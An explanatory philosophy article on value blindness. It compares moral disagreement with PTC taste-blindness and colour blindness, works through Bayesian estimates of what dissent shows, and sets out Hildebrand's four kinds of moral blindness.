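# Whether disagreement about values can show that some people are blind to them

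## What it means to be blind to a value

People often judge the worth of the same thing differently, and one explanation is that some of them cannot perceive the value at issue. Philosophers who think that people can be aware of goodness, cruelty or beauty somewhat as they see colours have called the inability to do so value blindness, by analogy with colour blindness. A person who cannot tell red from green looks at a red figure on a green background and honestly reports that there is no figure. The idea belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

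Suppose that at a dinner somebody tells a joke about another guest's stammer. Ana finds the joke cruel. Ben laughs, and when Ana objects he tells her that there was nothing wrong with it. Ana may conclude that Ben cannot see what is in front of him. She could be right, but her explanation is one of seven:

- They mean different things by "cruel". Ana means that the joke was likely to hurt, Ben that somebody intended it to hurt.
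- They hold different beliefs about the facts. Ben knows that the guest with the stammer wrote the joke.
- They give different weights to the same values. Ben notices the unkindness but cares more about friends being able to tease each other.
- One of them is biased. Ben is the teller's brother, or Ana has disliked the teller for years.
- One of them answered carelessly. Ben was half listening and said whatever would keep the evening going.
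- Ben is blind to the value. He heard the joke, knows the facts and has no stake in the matter, and its cruelty does not reach him.
- There is no fact about whether the joke was wrong, so neither of them can be right or mistaken about it.

Most of these explanations have long featured in arguments over whether morality is objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the death penalty as an example of a dispute that often depends on facts, since people hold different beliefs about its effects. It names self-interest as a distorting factor because people resist views that would make their own conduct immoral. It also lists lack of imagination, which comes closest to blindness. The encyclopedia's *Moral Epistemology* illustrates differing weights with the political left and right, who share core values such as fairness and freedom but interpret and rank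 them differently. The last explanation is associated with the philosopher John Mackie, who, on the usual reading, inferred from the variety of moral codes that there are no moral facts.

According to the same entry on moral epistemology, anyone who argues from a disagreement to its best explanation, as Mackie does, has to make a plausible case against the other explanations. The same applies to Ana. She can easily test several of them by asking Ben what he means by "cruel", finding out who wrote the joke, or asking him again when he is paying attention. Blindness is worth considering once these checks have failed to explain the disagreement, but even then, another possible explanation is that there was nothing to see.

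### Judging, perceiving and caring

A value judgement is a verdict that something is good, bad, right, wrong, beautiful or otherwise of worth. Value perception is direct awareness of a thing's worth, by feeling or by something like seeing, as opposed to inferring it or learning it from others. Early twentieth-century phenomenologists held that we perceive value through feeling. Value blindness is the lack of this perception for one value or a range of them. It can be narrow. Ben might miss cruelty in jokes but recognise it at once in a beating.

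A person can judge a value correctly without perceiving it. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, points out that what a belief is about does not settle how the believer came by it. I can believe that your shirt is blue because I see it or because you texted me to say so. Similarly, Ben could learn from Ana that jokes about stammers are cruel, and judge the next one correctly without perceiving its cruelty. Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, describes a man in roughly this position. Alex watches some hoodlums set fire to a cat. He recognises the animal's distress from its cries and behaviour, and works out from moral norms he has learnt that what they are doing is bad. He feels no revulsion or pity. Anyone who relied on disagreement to find blindness would miss Alex, because he agrees with everyone else that the act is bad.

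So someone can reach the correct verdict without perceiving the value, or perceive it and still judge or act wrongly. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and a Levite walk past a wounded man. In *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi (2015) allows that they may lack moral perception, or may have it but act on a contrary motive. An observer could not tell which from seeing them walk past. Similarly, someone who feels the cruelty of a joke as sharply as Ana does, but tells it anyway to get a laugh, is not blind to that cruelty.

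Caring only weakly about a value is clearly different from failing to perceive it, but philosophers dispute whether the same is true of total indifference. Maria von Herbert, who corresponded with Immanuel Kant, had studied his moral philosophy closely and wrote to him of "a vast emptiness" inside her. McGrath stipulates that she understands what morality requires and why, and compares her with Mary, the colour scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who has learnt everything about colour that books can teach but has lived in a black-and-white room and never seen red. On McGrath's account, Maria's emptiness is a defect of knowledge as well as of feeling, because morally important features of her surroundings no longer catch her attention and feeling no longer helps her to classify them. That would make Maria blind in one sense even if all her verdicts were correct. Internalists would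 go further and question whether those verdicts were sincere moral judgements. They hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on moral epistemology, that a moral judgement by its nature brings some motivation with it, though temptation or fear may outweigh it. They would therefore say that a person who calls an act wrong but feels no reluctance to do it is either insincere or not making a moral claim.

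A theory can also keep people from judging in line with what they perceive. McGrath discusses an example used by the philosopher James Hutton, in which Fred, a utilitarian, believes that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, and that slavery could be justified if it produced enough. Then he watches *Roots*, a television drama about American slavery, and changes his mind. Barney, who cannot feel emotion, watches it too but does not change his mind. A third viewer might feel everything that Fred feels but keep his theory, telling himself that the feeling is sentimental. He perceives the value and denies it. Audi's account allows for this, because it holds that moral perception commonly produces belief but need not, and that a person can see an inexcusable wrong while taking it for justified self-defence. The third viewer and Barney might give the same answer on a questionnaire,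 but a good argument against utilitarianism could persuade the third viewer to accept what he already feels, while no argument would give Barney the feeling.

### Whether anyone perceives value

Being blind to a value sets a person apart from others only if other people see that value. Whether people do see values is the question of moral perception.

Audi gives one of the fullest defences of the view that people can see wrongness. He distinguishes seeing a deed that is wrong, which a dog can do, from seeing its wrongness. He thinks people see wrongness by seeing the ordinary properties that make the deed wrong. Suppose families are queuing for food, and each should get one box. An onlooker sees a smaller family receive a larger box than the rest, and has a felt sense that the distribution does not fit the need. This sense blends with what the onlooker sees, and the onlooker does not derive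 it from a premise. Injustice has no shape or colour, and Audi thinks it is a mistake to expect a picture of it. He compares seeing injustice to seeing another person's anger through their red face and screaming. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because anger causes its signs, whereas the features of an act are the grounds of its wrongness. He replies that perception can respond to any reliable indicator, whether it is a cause or an effect.

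McGrath (2004), in *Moral knowledge by perception*, defended the related view that if we have moral knowledge at all, we get at least some of it by perception. She was replying to Mackie's claim that moral knowledge would require a special faculty which nobody has. Crow (2014) lists Terence Cuneo's "Reidian Moral Perception" among works by realists who hold that people literally perceive moral facts. In her 2025 paper, McGrath is more cautious about what vision contributes. A witness who sees a frustrated parent hit a child in a car park may see the blow as cruel, but McGrath says cruelty need not be part of the visual experience. Moral education has trained the witness's feelings, which direct attention to the blow and help the witness move from how it looks to the verdict "that was cruel".

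This comes close to the main doubt about moral perception, which is that the "seeing" is a fast judgement shaped by training. Väyrynen compares it with a trained physicist, Marie, who looks at a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible trails of vapour, and "sees" that a proton has gone by without having to work it out. Her experience gives little reason to think that protons appear in it, because years of practice explain the speed and the conviction well enough. Väyrynen explains the moral case in the same way. Norma, who has the normal feelings, and Alex both watch the cat being burned, and the badness strikes Norma at once. What she sees, together with her moral beliefs and habits, sets off a quick transition in thought, and the feelings that come with it make the whole seem like one experience. Väyrynen prefers this explanation because it uses only habits, inferences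 and emotional dispositions, which both sides already accept.

A further objection is that someone can come to see that slavery is wrong just by reading about it. Hutton concludes from this that moral experience is emotion. McGrath's reply seems right: a reader of *The Scarlet Letter* learns that Hester's letter is red without seeing it, and nobody infers that seeing red is not a perceptual experience. The philosopher David Faraci raises a harder objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* sets out. To see from a scowl that a woman is angry, one must already know that scowling goes with anger. If seeing that an act is good likewise takes prior knowledge of what goes with goodness, moral knowledge cannot begin with perception.

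Väyrynen's explanation is simpler, though it is a stronger objection to some defenders than to others. He argues against the claim that moral properties figure in the content of perceptual experience, and he notes that Audi does not make that claim. If Audi is right, Ben may lack a sensibility. But if Väyrynen is right, Ben may lack only certain beliefs and a certain upbringing, and Ana could supply some of what is missing by talking to him. That would make him unlike a colour-blind person, who cannot learn to see red through conversation. Training can also produce opposite responses. Someone who grew up in a family where mockery was a form of affection might find the joke warm as immediately as Ana found it cruel, so the immediacy of a response is little evidence of its accuracy.

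Even someone who sees a good or terrible act and feels nothing is not a clear example of blindness to a value. The philosopher Preston Werner argues for moral perception by contrasting an ordinary observer, who is moved when he sees a father hug his child, with one who lacks emotional empathy and feels nothing. Werner explains the difference by saying that only the ordinary observer perceives the goodness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that the unmoved observer's perceptual system may be no different, so that he also perceives the goodness but fails to respond for some other reason.

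### Why the diagnosis needs an independent check

Ana says that Ben is blind to the cruelty, but Ben can answer that she is imagining it. Audi grants that people can seem to perceive a wrong that isn't there. For example, a vigorous exchange that two friends had planned might look like intimidation to an onlooker. We can't tell from the disagreement alone whether Ben has missed the cruelty or Ana has imagined it.

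A third party can settle a dispute about a red figure on a green ground by measuring the light, but no such instrument exists for cruelty. Sayre-McCord (2013) writes in *Epistemology, Moral* that virtually no one holds that value itself, as opposed to the things that have it, is literally visible or audible. Ana's certainty doesn't help either, since confidence alone is not evidence of knowledge when others are equally confident of the opposite. An old complaint about intuition is that it comes with no criterion for telling true intuitions from false ones. McGrath accepts that moral experience would still be moral experience if it misled us systematically.

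To diagnose someone as blind to a value, we need a way of telling who judged correctly that does not rely on the disputed judgements. Consulting a better judge will often fail to provide one. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that a moral expert must know the correct moral theory, so the expert is a utilitarian if utilitarianism is correct and a Kantian if Kant's theory is. People who disagree about the theory will then disagree about whom to consult. Sinhababu, in *The reliable route from nonmoral evidence to moral conclusions*, proposes to sort the psychological processes that produce beliefs, measure what proportion of each one's beliefs are true, and infer from this how probable a given moral belief is. The measuring is the hard part, because it requires some beliefs whose truth we can establish without trusting the disputed moral judgements.

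Ordinary evidence can still show whether Ben noticed the guest go red and look at his plate. If he did not, he missed the facts on which the cruelty depended, and this alone might explain his verdict. If he noticed all of it and still found nothing wrong, the remaining question is about the value itself, and ordinary evidence cannot help answer it.

### What a blind person would be missing

Metaethical theories disagree about what, if anything, Ben fails to perceive.

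- Moral realism holds that there are moral truths which do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels, so Ben is missing a fact that would be there even if nobody could perceive it.
- On a response-dependence view, the responses of suitable people in suitable conditions fix what is valuable, much as some philosophers think they fix what is brown, and Ben is missing a response that such people would have.
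- For a relativist the truth of a moral claim varies with the standards of a group or a person, so Ben may be missing nothing except a grasp of Ana's standards, and some relativists would call their disagreement faultless.
- Expressivism treats value judgements as expressions of attitude, and Ben is missing an attitude that Ana has and would like him to share.
- An error theorist thinks that moral claims try to state facts and that there are none to state, so Ben is missing nothing and the mistake is Ana's.

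The comparison with colour blindness fits the first two theories best, because under both there is something Ben can be wrong about. Response-dependence has its own difficulty, because its defenders have to say who the suitable people are. If people count as suitable only when they find such jokes cruel, Ana is right by definition.

Three questions arise whenever one side calls the other blind to a value. The first is whether anyone is blind, or whether one of the more ordinary explanations accounts for the disagreement. The second is what could settle the conflict when the parties have agreed on no criterion of correctness and each disputes the other's verdict. The third is whether the disagreement shows that someone is mistaken, that a particular person is mistaken, or only that two people respond differently to the same thing.

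## Bitter powder and colour plates: when disagreement exposes a missing sense

In 1931 Arthur Fox, a chemist at the DuPont company, was pouring a whitish powder called phenylthiocarbamide (PTC) into a bottle when some of it got into the air. C. R. Noller, another chemist in the room, complained of a bitter taste, but Fox tasted nothing. According to Scienceline (2013), Fox then licked the powder and declared it tasteless, while Noller licked it and found it even more bitter. The two men were in the same position as Ana and Ben with the joke. Noller could say that Fox had a defective tongue, and Fox could say that Noller was imagining the taste.

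Fox gave the powder to other people and found that some called it strongly bitter and others tasteless. He first announced the split as 60% bitter and 40% tasteless. He and the geneticist Albert Blakeslee then set up an exhibit at the 1931 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, where visitors tasted the crystals and pulled a lever on a voting machine. *Comparing Sensory Experience Across Individuals* (Bartoshuk, 2000) reports that of more than 2,500 people who took part, 65.5% found PTC bitter, 28% found it tasteless and the rest reported some other taste. *Discovery of bitter-taste gene is sweet* (Travis) puts the share who find it intensely bitter at about 70%.

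These counts could not show who was right, because the voting machine would have recorded the same totals if two thirds of the visitors had imagined the bitterness.

A blind sorting test can show whether someone tastes PTC. The University of Delaware's *PTC tasting* describes the version that Harris and Kalmus published in 1950. The subject tries a series of solutions, each twice as strong as the last, until he says he can taste something. He then gets eight cups, four of that solution and four of plain water, and has to sort them. If he sorts them correctly, he moves to a weaker solution, and if not, to a stronger one. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so a person who knows there are four of each but tastes nothing will sort them correctly one time in 70, and at two strengths in a row one time in 4,900. Fox could have tested Noller this way without tasting anything himself,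 by filling the cups, marking them underneath and watching Noller sort them.

Biologists later explained the difference. Blakeslee studied 103 families and found that when neither parent could taste PTC, none of their children, 22 in all, could either. In 2003 Kim and colleagues traced much of the variation to TAS2R38, a gene for a bitter-taste receptor. The gene has two common forms, PAV and AVI, named for the amino acids at three positions in the receptor. People with two copies of AVI are mostly non-tasters, and people with at least one copy of PAV are mostly tasters. Researchers have also produced both receptors in the laboratory, where they can measure the response to PTC without anyone tasting it. *Perceived Bitterness of Antidesma bunius Berries Is Inversely Related to hTAS2R38-PAV Diplotype* reports that the PAV receptor's sensitivity to PTC closely matched that of people who carry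 it, while the AVI receptor did not respond at any concentration tested.

People do not divide neatly into tasters and non-tasters. *Sensitivity of Genome-Wide-Association Signals to Phenotyping Strategy* explains that "non-taster" usually means someone who notices PTC only at much higher concentrations. According to the University of Delaware review, three of 30 people changed category when researchers retested them after a year, and one person's threshold varied 250-fold over several days. When 911 people rated the bitterness of a paper strip soaked in PTC, their scores did not fall into two groups. So even this blindness is a matter of degree, and where one draws the line depends partly on the test.

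### Dalton and the Ishihara plates

Another chemist, John Dalton, discovered a missing sense in himself. Bennett (2001), in *Two chapters on Issues in Empiricism*, dates the earliest record of colour blindness to Dalton's report of 1794, and adds that nobody thinks Dalton was the first to have it. Dalton noticed that a pink geranium looked blue to him by daylight and red by candlelight. Of the people he asked, only his brother saw the same change. He guessed that the fluid in his eyes was tinted blue, and asked that a doctor examine his eyes after his death. The doctor found the fluid clear. In the 1990s researchers recovered DNA from the preserved tissue and concluded that Dalton had lacked one of the three pigments that normal colour vision depends on. Dalton correctly recognised his colour blindness despite being wrong about its cause, so a diagnosis can be sound before anyone knows the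 mechanism.

Bennett has an explanation for why nobody had reported the condition earlier. Learning that an apple is red tells you little more about what it will do, apart from how it will look. Size and shape affect almost everything a thing does. A person who could not tell large from small would keep finding that things did not fit, whereas a colour-blind person can go a lifetime without noticing the condition. Blindness to a value might also go undetected if the value showed only in people's responses to it.

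Shinobu Ishihara, a Japanese ophthalmologist, published his test plates in 1917. Each plate is a disc of dots that vary in size and lightness. On many, dots of one hue form a numeral against dots of another, and Ishihara chose hues that people with red-green colour blindness confuse. Because the lightness varies within both the numeral and the background, they cannot find the numeral by looking for darker dots. The set also helps rule out other explanations of a wrong answer. Everyone should be able to read the first plate, so anyone who fails it may be careless or pretending. On some plates a colour-blind person reads a different number from everyone else, typically a 3 where others read an 8. A few plates carry a numeral that many colour-blind people can read but most other people cannot, because the differences in hue hide it from them.

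Taste has a similar reversal. The berries of the tree *Antidesma bunius* taste less bitter to people with the PAV form of the gene, which makes PTC taste bitter. Failing to taste one thing does not make a person's palate worse in general. Likewise, Ben might miss the cruelty in a joke but notice affection in it that Ana misses.

### What made the diagnosis sound

Five things support the conclusion that Fox lacked a sense and that Noller was not imagining one:

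- Both men judged the same stimulus, powder from the same bottle.
- A chemist can tell PTC from water, and an instrument can measure the light from a coloured dot, without relying on the disputed sense.
- Tasters pass a blind sorting test, and non-tasters can verify that they have passed.
- There is a known mechanism, a receptor that responds to PTC in one form and not in the other.
- Tasters draw a distinction that non-tasters cannot draw, however carefully they try.

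The joke meets the first condition if Ana and Ben both heard all of it. It meets the second only in part, since a recording would show what the teller said and how the guest reacted, and Ben may accept all of that. The third is harder to meet. An experimenter can fill the cups correctly by reading the label on the powder bottle, but nobody can pick four cruel jokes and four harmless ones without first making the judgements in dispute. The experimenter could instead choose the jokes by whether their targets later said they were hurt. If Ana sorted them correctly, she would show that she can detect hurt, but Ben could accept that and still deny that hurting someone makes a joke wrong.

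Ana might do better with the fifth condition. If she and ten other people, working separately, sort a hundred jokes the same way, and Ben cannot predict how they will sort the next one, they are responding to something he misses. However, people who share strict rules of ritual purity could agree just as closely about which dishes are clean, and a visitor's failure to follow their sorting would not mean that the visitor was blind to a real impurity. Even if Ben could predict how the jokes would be sorted, that would not prove that he perceives the cruelty, since he might, like Alex, be applying norms he has learnt.

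Finding a mechanism would not settle the matter either. A gene that made people laugh at stammers would explain Ben's response, just as a gene that made people flinch at such jokes would explain Ana's. The receptor helps in the case of PTC because chemists can show by other means that there is PTC in the cup.

### How much a dissenting verdict is worth

Even without a sorting test, a person's verdict can be evidence of blindness. Its strength depends on three numbers, which Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines. Suppose that 30% of people are non-tasters, which is close to what the early surveys found. Suppose also, for illustration, that non-tasters say "tasteless" 95% of the time and that tasters, through haste or a blocked nose, say it 5% of the time. The probability that somebody who says "tasteless" is a non-taster is then

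(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.320 ≈ 0.89.

In a group of 1,000 people, 285 non-tasters and 35 tasters would call the powder tasteless. An observer who assumed that each of these 320 people was a non-taster would be right in 89% of cases.

Now suppose that only 2% of people are blind to some value, and that they dissent from the usual verdict 95% of the time. Suppose also that 20% of the people who perceive the value dissent, perhaps because they weigh it differently, hold a theory that overrides it or have the facts wrong. Among 1,000 people, 19 who are blind to the value and 196 who perceive it would dissent. A dissenter's chance of being blind to it is therefore 19 in 215, or about 9%.

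A dissenter's chance of being blind is low here mainly because blindness is rare. If the sighted dissented only 5% of the time, as in the first example, that chance would still be only about 28%. If they dissented 20% of the time but 30% of people were blind, it would be 67%.

Asking again helps when the errors are random. Taste researchers do this routinely. *Variations in the TAS2R38 gene among college students in Hubei* describes a test that presented PTC and distilled water in random order and accepted a result only after three positive responses at the same concentration. If each dissent by a sighted person were an independent slip, the probability of blindness in the 2% example would rise from 9% after one dissent to 69% after three in a row. But a person who thinks that friends should be free to tease each other will excuse the third joke for the same reason as the first, so repeating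 the question would add almost no evidence of blindness.

Nobody knows how many people are blind to a given value, how often people who perceive it dissent, or how often people who are blind to it dissent. The last figure might be low if many blind people resemble Alex. If the blind and the sighted dissented equally often, dissent would be no evidence of blindness. A survey can measure the total rate of dissent, but a total of 21.5% would fit a population in which nobody was blind as well as it fits the example above. To get the separate figures, a researcher would first have to sort people into blind and sighted by some means other than their verdicts.

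### If the tasters died out

Fox lacked a response that most people have. Whether he was also mistaken when he called the powder tasteless depends on what it is for something to be bitter.

Bennett, who called the powder phenol for short, imagined that all the tasters died out, leaving only people who found it tasteless. He thought that phenol would then have become tasteless, although nothing in the powder had changed. No change in people could turn a cube into a sphere in this way, because the cube would still not roll and would still leave square dents in wax.

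Bennett's later account of colours and tastes, which he draws from John Locke, explains the difference. To have a colour or taste, on this account, is to be disposed to produce a certain kind of experience in normal perceivers in standard circumstances. *Truth and Taste* defends a similar view, on which a claim about a thing's taste is true because the thing has the relevant disposition. Response-dependence views extend this idea to value. In a 1989 symposium on *Dispositional Theories of Value*, David Lewis proposed that a thing is a value if we would be disposed to value it when we had imagined it as fully as possible. To value something, in his sense, is to desire to desire it. Mark Johnston, who introduced the term "response-dependent" in the same symposium, preferred an account that gave reasons a larger role.

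It is hard to decide who the suitable people are, even for PTC. Choosing the majority doesn't clearly settle it, because the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides Western populations into supertasters, medium tasters and non-tasters, each about a third, and it isn't obvious which third is normal. For beauty, Hume relied on the responses of good judges.

Anyone who holds a response-dependence view also has to decide whether who counts as a suitable person can change. Bennett remarks that a thing does not lose its power to affect perceivers merely because there are none, just as sugar can be soluble in tea when there is no tea. If "bitter" means bitter to people with tongues like those of today's tasters, phenol would stay bitter after the tasters died out. It would become tasteless only if "bitter" means bitter to whoever is alive at the time. The first reading seems at least as natural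 to me, because the survivors could read the old reports, look up the gene and work out that they were missing a taste.

The other way to deal with conflicting responses is to let them all be correct. In *Color Relationalism*, Cohen considers a thing that looks one colour to one perceiver and another colour to a second. He thinks it would be too sceptical to say that neither is right, since that would come close to making everyone wrong about every colour. He thinks it would be arbitrary to say that only one is right, since any apparent reason to favour one perceiver is matched by a reason to favour the other. He concludes that both are right, because a thing can be red for one perceiver and not for another, just as Aristotle can be Alexander's teacher without being Cleopatra's. Cohen still allows for mistakes, such as hallucinating a pink elephant or not realising that street lamps are changing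 how a car looks.

If the powder is bitter for Noller and tasteless for Fox, both reports are true, but the two chemists no longer seem to disagree. Cohen replies, in the case of colours, that people in conversation usually have in mind some shared group of perceivers and circumstances. If the chemists were choosing an ingredient for a cough syrup, "bitter" would mean bitter to most customers, and Fox would be wrong to call the powder tasteless.

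In a faultless disagreement, as Max Kölbel defines it, one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. John MacFarlane explains how this might be possible by making truth depend on the standards of whoever assesses a claim. Noller and Fox are then disagreeing about the same claim, that the powder is bitter, which is true as Noller assesses it and false as Fox does. On such views, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no spectator will count both statements as true, because the spectator also assesses them by a single standard. "Faultless" therefore means less than it seems to. Noller can grant that Fox reported his experience correctly and had no reason to say anything else, but he must still hold that what Fox said is false.

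*Talking with Vultures* (Wright 2017) distinguishes MacFarlane's position from the view that a claim's truth depends on the standards of the person who made it. The two views differ when that person's standards later change. In one study, researchers retested 110 people after about 15 years and found that two had switched between taster and non-taster. Suppose a woman called PTC bitter when she was young and can no longer taste it. On MacFarlane's view she should take back what she said, because it is false by her present standards, whereas on the other view she can let it stand, because it was true by the standards she had when she said it. Most people would probably let it stand and say that they can no longer taste the bitterness, which counts against MacFarlane in this case.

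### The realist's reply

If value were like bitterness as these relative views describe it, Ben could lack a response to cruelty without being mistaken. Moral realists answer that values differ from bitterness in cases like Bennett's. Suppose that everyone who minded cruelty died out and the survivors enjoyed it. Most of us would say that the survivors were worse people, not that cruelty had become acceptable. A defender of response-dependence can agree by tying badness to the responses people actually have now. But the survivors could tie their word "bad" to their own responses in the same way, and then neither group could show that the other was wrong. Lewis thought that this move made the worry harder to express but did not remove it.

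Realists can also question how closely moral disputes resemble the one about the powder. Fox and Noller would have kept disagreeing no matter how much chemistry they knew or how carefully they reasoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist even in ideal circumstances. Realists tend to agree that radical disagreements trouble them most, but they doubt there are many, because better information and further reflection might resolve most actual disputes.

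The powder's toxicity gives realists a better comparison than its taste does. PTC is toxic to rats, and according to the University of Delaware review, a complete non-taster who swallowed all the solutions in the Harris and Kalmus test would come close to a lethal dose. Dennis Drayna, a geneticist whom Travis quotes, says that the sense of bitterness protects us from swallowing poisons. If the tasters died out, the powder might no longer be bitter, but it would be just as poisonous. A realist can say that revulsion at cruelty is likewise a fallible warning of something that exists whether or not anyone feels the revulsion. Such warnings can be false alarms, since some bitter foods are harmless, as *Association of phenylthiocarbamide perception with anthropometric variables* notes. A person who never feels revulsion at cruelty lacks a warning and may make serious mistakes.

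But researchers can show that PTC is poisonous by giving it to rats, however it tastes to anyone. Realists about value have no comparable procedure that both sides of a moral dispute would accept. Realists about colour face a version of this difficulty. Michael Tye, Alex Byrne and David Hilbert say it is easy to state what makes a perceiver right, which is that the thing looks a certain colour to them and is that colour. Cohen agrees that this is true, but objects that it does not explain why one perceiver meets the condition and another does not. In the same way, Ana, who finds the joke cruel, sees correctly if it is cruel, and Ben, who finds it harmless, sees correctly if it is harmless.

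## Hildebrand's account of the morally blind

Dietrich von Hildebrand (1889–1977), a German Catholic philosopher, looked for evidence of value blindness in a person's character. He argued that pride, and a craving for whatever pleases, can destroy a person's ability to feel certain values. At first he also thought that the morally blind were always partly to blame for their condition. Palliser (2018), in *La ceguera moral y sus tipos en Hildebrand*, believes that Hildebrand was the first philosopher to study the kinds and causes of moral blindness in detail. If Hildebrand was right, the way people live could give us some evidence of who is blind to a value before we settle whose value judgements are correct.

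### Values that we feel

Hildebrand was a phenomenologist. Phenomenologists, beginning with Edmund Husserl, try to describe experience as we have it before they explain it. Husserl supervised Hildebrand's doctorate, and in his lectures on ethics he imagined a being that was blind to feeling as some people are blind to colour. He thought moral words would have no content for such a being. It might learn, as Alex did, which acts people condemn, but not what they found in those acts to condemn.

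Max Scheler, a close friend of Hildebrand's until 1922, built an ethics on the idea that we perceive values by feeling them. He counted feeling as a third higher power of the mind, alongside intellect and will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* (2011), he thought that we "see" a painting's beauty just as we see its colours. He also held that values have an objective order, from pleasure at the bottom to holiness at the top, and that we feel this order when we give up one thing for another, as when someone turns down more ice cream for their health. People can still find different values in the same thing. A cow has one value for a Hindu and another for a rancher, but neither need be blind, because both may feel that the holy ranks above the merely vital.

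Scheler borrowed the idea of *ressentiment* from Friedrich Nietzsche to explain why some people value things wrongly. Ressentiment is a lasting grudge that people form when they cannot get something, or cannot strike back at those who have it. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and tells himself they are sour, but he still thinks sweetness is good. A person with ressentiment comes to think sweetness itself is worthless. Hildebrand described something similar in manuscripts he left unpublished. *Von Hildebrand on the Roots of Moral Evil* (2023) illustrates this with Jack, who cannot bear that John is more intelligent than he is, and so makes himself believe that intelligence is not worth having. Envious people often know they are envious, whereas Jack probably does not know what he is doing. But he must have perceived the value of intelligence at some point, or he would have had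 nothing to resent.

Nicolai Hartmann, whose *Ethics* appeared in 1926, offered an explanation that doesn't blame anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolai Hartmann*, he thought that values are timeless, as numbers are, and that people have explored only part of their realm. At any time our awareness "cuts out a little circle of something seen", and the circle moves from one age to the next. Hartmann associated courage and self-control with the ancient Greeks, and brotherly love with Christianity. What an individual can see also changes with age and maturity. On this view everyone misses most values most of the time, including any philosopher who calls others blind. In *Moral Values*, Hartmann admitted that his own survey was limited in this way, writing that we can view the whole realm only through the groups of values that happen to be accessible to us.

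Hildebrand agreed with Scheler that values are objective and that we feel them, but he thought Scheler was wrong to count pleasure among them. A compliment matters to me only because it pleases me, whereas a generous act of forgiveness matters in itself. Hildebrand used the word "value" only for this second kind of importance. In his view, people usually do wrong by choosing what pleases them over what has value. Somebody who goes to a party when a friend is in distress may see his friend's need and know that helping would be better, but go because he would enjoy the party.

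Cajthaml and Vohánka (2019), in *The moral philosophy of Dietrich von Hildebrand*, treat moral blindness as one of three central ideas in Hildebrand's ethics, together with value and what he called the value response, which is the admiration, joy or action that a value calls for. Hildebrand thought that particular responses grow out of standing attitudes, and that blindness begins in these attitudes. Love for a person lasts while we are thinking about something else, and a lasting openness to music lets particular pieces move us. Someone who lacks that openness can hear one fine piece after another and feel nothing. In the same way, he thought, a person with a defective standing attitude to morality will not feel some of the values in front of them.

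### The four kinds

In his 1922 book on morality and the knowledge of values, Hildebrand distinguished four kinds of moral blindness. A morally blind person does not feel the value at all, just as a deaf person does not hear the beauty of a melody. Hildebrand did not count as blind those who feel a value clearly but deny it because of a theory, like the viewer of *Roots* who dismisses his own feelings as sentimental, or those who deliberately look away.

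In the mildest kind, which Hildebrand called blindness of subsumption, a person accepts a value but does not see that his own act violates it. For example, a married man meets a woman, feels a shallow but violent passion for her, and begins to take liberties. He still understands the value of fidelity but no longer notices that he is violating it, although he would have seen this clearly before he met her. Passion alone does not produce the blindness, since many people feel a strong temptation, see exactly what is wrong with it, and resist it. The man must also already have a certain attitude. He respects morality and dislikes immorality, but he welcomes everything agreeable and has never resolved to give it up when it involves something wrong.

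Habit produces a second and more serious kind of blindness. A person who values truthfulness tells a lie to get out of a difficulty and feels remorse. He goes on telling lies, the remorse weakens, and in the end truthfulness no longer seems important to him. Here too, the repeated act has this effect only on someone with the wrong attitude. Lying does not dull a person who sincerely repents each time and seriously resolves to stop. The person it dulls is lax: he wants to avoid sin but would like to have to fight it in as few areas as possible, and he is too proud to admit a fault easily.

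Someone with partial blindness is blind to a whole type of value. Hildebrand's example is a person who feels the value of justice and truthfulness but thinks chastity as irrelevant to morality as being talkative, or even regards it as a weakness. The cause is a conditional commitment to morality. Such a person will give up pleasure and pride up to a point and no further. Hildebrand thought that higher values are harder to perceive, and this led him to describe two forms of partial blindness:

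- In the constitutive form, a person perceives lower values such as truthfulness but misses higher ones such as humility. The conditional commitment is enough to cause this, because only people who have at least in principle turned away from their cravings can perceive the highest values.
- In the obscuring form, a person misses one value but perceives others just as high. This requires a particular craving as well, which the person does not want to fight and which hides the one value that stands in its way.

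The gravest kind is total blindness to moral values, which may be indifferent or hostile. Mozart's Don Juan is indifferent. He will violate any moral value to get what he wants, because he has directed his whole life towards pleasure. Iago in *Othello* and Rakitin in *The Brothers Karamazov* are hostile. They hate goodness, and Hildebrand attributed their blindness to a diabolical pride. He added that in real life pride and the pursuit of pleasure usually occur together.

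Hildebrand blamed the morally blind because he thought their blindness came from a stance they had freely taken towards morality, not from a missing talent or a damaged organ, as in people born deaf, whom nobody blames. But he also said that the attitude behind the married man's blindness lies below the level of consciousness, and it seems unfair to blame people for something they cannot notice in themselves. His later book *Ethics* partly answers this objection. In *Dietrich von Hildebrand*, a review of that book, Nemes explains that we are only indirectly responsible for some things. We cannot acquire a virtue just by willing it, but we can prepare the way, and others may blame us if we never try. The married man could not have made himself see what he was doing once passion had blinded him, but he could have stopped meeting the woman earlier, when he still saw it.

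### The woman who accepts polygamy

In *Graven Images* (1957), Hildebrand discussed a case that this account does not fit. A Muslim woman grows up in a society where men have several wives, and she sees nothing wrong with it. Hildebrand thought that polygamy was wrong and put her at a disadvantage in every respect. Since she gains nothing from it, her own cravings cannot be what blinds her. Everyone around her has always accepted polygamy, and she takes it for granted, as she does sleep. Hildebrand concluded that we can hardly hold her responsible for her blindness. A few outstanding people have broken with a tradition and grasped values that it hid from them, but he doubted that we could blame anyone for lacking the strength to do the same.

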